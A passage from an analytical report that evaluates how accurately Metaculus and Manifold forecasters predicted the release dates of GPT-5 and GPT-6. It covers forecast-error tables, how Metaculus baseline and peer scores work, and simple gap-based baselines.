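| By about January 2024 | Conditional: legislation, copy without scores | about 580 days | 17 November 2025 | 102 days late | yes |
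| 28 May 2024 | Manifold, estimated | 436 days | end of 2024 | 219 days early | unknown |
| 20 September 2024 | Manifold, estimated | 321 days | 10 February 2025 | 178 days early | unknown |
| Uncertain: 22 December 2024 or 12 March 2025 | Announcement question | 228 or 148 days | 5 July 2025 | 33 days early | yes |
| 13 April 2025 | Manifold, estimated | 116 days | 5 August 2025 | 2 days early | yes |
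| 12 July 2025 | Manifold, estimated | 26 days | 16 August 2025 | 9 days late | yes |
| 7 August 2025 | Announcement question | none | 14 August 2025 | 7 days late | yes |
| 7 August 2025 | Availability question | none | 12 August 2025 | 5 days late | yes |

The date in the first row is the date of *When will GPT-5 come out?* (2023), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong that reported the Metaculus forecast. Most of the Manifold medians are interpolated from monthly prices. For example, the September 2024 prices on *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model expected to be called* give a 50% point of about 10 February 2025. The April 2025 estimate uses the thinly traded markets listed on Manifold's *Will GPT-5 be released before Apr 2024?*, so its error of only two days owes a lot to luck.

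The errors shrink from about eleven months to about one month and then to days. But the eleven forecasts are not independent tests, because they all concern one launch. If OpenAI had released GPT-5 in September 2024, the December 2023 forecast would have looked very accurate, and there would have been no forecasts after the launch. Successive forecasts also came from many of the same people, who were using much of the same information.

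The same caution applies to the last column. The outcome fell within the middle half of the forecast in seven of the eight rows where it is known. Over many unrelated questions, a rate that far above one half would mean that the forecasts were too wide, but these rows all concern one launch, so they cannot show that. Some of the ranges were also so wide that the outcome could easily fall inside them. The range for the legislation copy with scores covered 441 days.

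### What the baseline and peer scores measure

Metaculus scores the whole curve, not just the median. For a date question it takes the natural logarithm of the curve's height on the date when the event happened. The April 2024 copy of the *Scores FAQ* from Metaculus gives this formula for the baseline score:

Baseline score = 100 × (ln *p* − ln *b*) / 2

Here *p* is the height of the forecaster's curve at the outcome, on a scale where a flat curve over the whole date range has a height of 1, and *b* is the height of an even spread. On a question with one open end, like the two about GPT-5, *b* is 0.95, because the even spread leaves a 5% probability for dates beyond that end. A score of zero means the forecast did only as well as the even spread. The best possible score is about +183 and the worst about −230.

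For example, the announcement question's last forecast put a 25% probability on the 15 days from 30 July to 14 August, or about 1.67% a day. That is about 20 times the 0.082% a day that comes from spreading 95% evenly over the question's 1,157 days. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, and multiplying half of that by 100 gives a score of about 150.

Metaculus displays a score of only 7.0 for the announcement question because it averages over the whole scheduled period, weighting every moment equally and counting the days after an early resolution as zero. Without those zeros, people could gain by exaggerating the chance of an early event, since only an early event would end the scoring early. The question was live for 876 of its 1,156 scheduled days. Over the live days alone, the average was about 9.2, which corresponds to a curve about 1.2 times as high on the right date as the even spread.

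The crowd's modest lead over an even spread came late, and for most of the question's life the crowd probably did no better than an even spread, which scores zero. The 5 July reading scores about 63 points. If it dates from 12 March 2025 and the score did not fall afterwards, the last 148 days added about 8.1 points to the final average. Since that average was only 7.0, the previous two years must have averaged slightly below zero. If the reading dates from December, the earlier average was lower still. The readings from 2023 fit this pattern, as a curve like the deepfake conditional's would have scored about −35.

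The time-averaging also gave forecasters little reason to update in the last week. Each day counted for 1/1,156 of the score, so a forecaster who switched to a perfect forecast a day before launch would have gained about 0.03 points.

Metaculus defines the peer score as 100 times the average difference between a forecast's log score and each of the other forecasters' log scores on the same question. The general formula doesn't divide by 2, but the published limits of ±408 for continuous questions, which include date questions, only make sense if Metaculus halves the result for them too.

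| | Announcement question | Availability question |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline score | 7.0 | 11.6 |
| Peer score | 59.2 | 47.0 |
| Height relative to an even spread, while live | 1.2 times | 1.35 times |
| Height relative to the typical forecaster, while live | 4.8 times | 3.4 times |

The crowd's forecast was far more accurate than its typical member's but barely more accurate than spreading probability evenly across the possible dates. The typical forecaster therefore did much worse than an even spread. On the announcement question, the typical forecaster gave the correct date about a quarter of the probability that an even spread would have given it.

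The gap between the crowd's score and its members' scores is mostly a result of averaging. Suppose one forecaster's curve has a height of 4 on the right date, and another's, drawn narrowly around the wrong month, has a height of 0.01 there, the lowest that Metaculus allows. The average curve has a height of about 2, which earns a baseline score of about 37 and a peer score of about 115, although it adds no information to the two forecasts. Logarithmic scoring gives a very low score to a narrow curve that misses, and an average of many curves rarely misses so completely. In 2025 Metaculus put the community prediction's average peer score across the site at 12.9. A score of 59.2 therefore suggests that many forecasters were far too sure of a wrong date, and it is weak evidence that the crowd predicted the date well.

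The baseline scores are unimpressive compared with Metaculus's average for continuous questions, which was 13 as of November 2023. The comparison is rough because a baseline score depends on the date range that the question's author chose. With an upper bound in 2030, the same forecasts would have scored higher because the even spread would have covered more dates. AI also seems to be hard to forecast. *Mantic Monday 4/24/23* (2023) describes an analysis by Vasco Grilo, who found that Metaculus forecasters beat simple priors on AI questions, but by less than they did on average.

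### The 33-month rule

An even spread is an easy baseline to beat. A more natural baseline repeats the 33-month gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, which puts GPT-5 on 28 December 2025. In mid-2024 a Reddit user, dogesator, argued for December 2025 on this basis. The post also relied on a remark by Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, about what models would do in a year and a half, and on the expected supply of Nvidia's B200 chips.

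Other users objected that competition would force OpenAI to move faster, and one thought a release in the first quarter of 2025 or earlier was plausible. The user dogesator replied that rivals would push OpenAI to make GPT-5 better by a fixed date rather than release it sooner, and that the gap between full generations had never shrunk. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 did shrink, to 877 days.

The rule's date was 143 days late, less than half the error of the Metaculus crowd in December 2023, which was more than 300 days early. The rule was also more accurate than Manifold's traders in May and September 2024. By the 5 July reading, the Metaculus crowd was more accurate than the rule, with an error of 33 days, because the rule does not use news.

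This success depends on choosing the right rule, which is much easier once the release date is known. The gaps between successive releases from GPT-1 to GPT-4 were 248, 469 and 1,020 days. Adding their average to GPT-4's release date gives 13 October 2024 for GPT-5, which is 298 days too early and close to what the crowd expected. Each gap was also about twice the one before. *When will GPT-5 come out?* extended that pattern and got the beginning of 2029, more than three years too late.

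### Drift as bias or as normal updating

The median on the announcement question moved from September 2024 to July 2025 and then to August. Even a sound forecast drifts somewhat later as time passes without an announcement, so the drift alone doesn't show that the earlier forecasts were too optimistic.

Suppose the chance of a release is the same every day and the median wait is nine months. After a month without a release, the median wait is still nine months, so the median date has moved a month later even though the forecaster made no mistake. A long drift is visible only in the half of cases where the release takes more than nine months, because in the others the release comes sooner and the question closes. A sound forecaster cannot expect the date to move later on average, counting the cases where the release comes early, because then the forecast should have been later from the start.

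The Metaculus median moved less than this simple model would predict. It shifted by roughly 290 days in the 376 or 456 days between the December 2023 and 5 July readings. The expected wait shrank from about nine months to between four and six and a half months.

A better test of bias is where the actual release date, 7 August 2025, fell on the early forecast curves. On the deepfake conditional, the chance of a release that late or later was about 18%. On the 5 July reading it was about 40%, which is unremarkable. The crowd's 2023 forecasts were too early, but unbiased forecasters could easily miss by this much once.

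Two other Metaculus questions about OpenAI had last medians later than the official result, but this is weak evidence of the opposite fault, because a last median is almost bound to be late. Up-to-date forecasters put no probability on days that have passed, so unless they know the exact day, their median falls after it. *When will OpenAI make the GPT-4 model available for free ChatGPT users?* (TNTOutburst, 2023) had a last median of 10 June 2024, 25 days after the official result. *When will OpenAI release an AI that significantly improves on GPT-4's factual accuracy?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) had a last median of 16 November 2024, 187 days after the result, and Metaculus took until August 2024 to rule that a model released in May had qualified.

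### The GPT-6 question

Two weeks after the launch, another Metaculus user, exmateriae (2025), in *When will OpenAI release GPT-6?*, asked about the next model. Three readings survive, dated here by the latest news stories on the copied pages:

| Reading | Forecasters | 25% point | Median date | 75% point | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 15 | 11 November 2026 | 6 May 2027 | 29 January 2028 | 245 days late |
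| October 2025 | 16 | 26 September 2026 | 9 March 2027 | 15 December 2027 | 187 days late |
| November 2025 | 17 | 27 October 2026 | 27 May 2027 | 16 November 2027 | 266 days late |

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited group of organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT users and developers were to follow "in the coming days". If the question requires wider access, the official date could be slightly later, but the forecast errors would hardly change. No resolution of the question and no Metaculus forecast from 2026 was found. The nearest later evidence is Manifold's *Will OpenAI release a model referred to as "GPT-6" before June 1st*, which stood at 9% in May 2026. GPT-6 did not arrive that month, as those traders expected, but the price doesn't show whether they expected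 it in September.

Unlike the earlier forecasts, which were too early, the crowd's forecasts about a year before GPT-6's release were six to nine months too late. The release came before the 25th percentile of all three readings. The medians are noisy because there were so few forecasters, and the median date moved by almost three months between October and November. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that Metaculus forecasters always expect OpenAI's models too soon.

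The 33-month rule was more accurate than the crowd on GPT-5, but the same kind of rule was less accurate than the crowd on GPT-6. Repeating the 877 days between GPT-4 and GPT-5 would have put GPT-6 on 1 January 2028, 485 days late. The average of all four earlier gaps gives 23 May 2027, close to two of the three medians, and the average of the first three gaps had also come close to the crowd's date for GPT-5. That may be a coincidence, but forecasters who started from a typical gap and adjusted only a little would have arrived at roughly these dates. A typical gap was too short for GPT-5, which came 877 days after GPT-4, and too long for GPT-6, which came 392 days after GPT-5.
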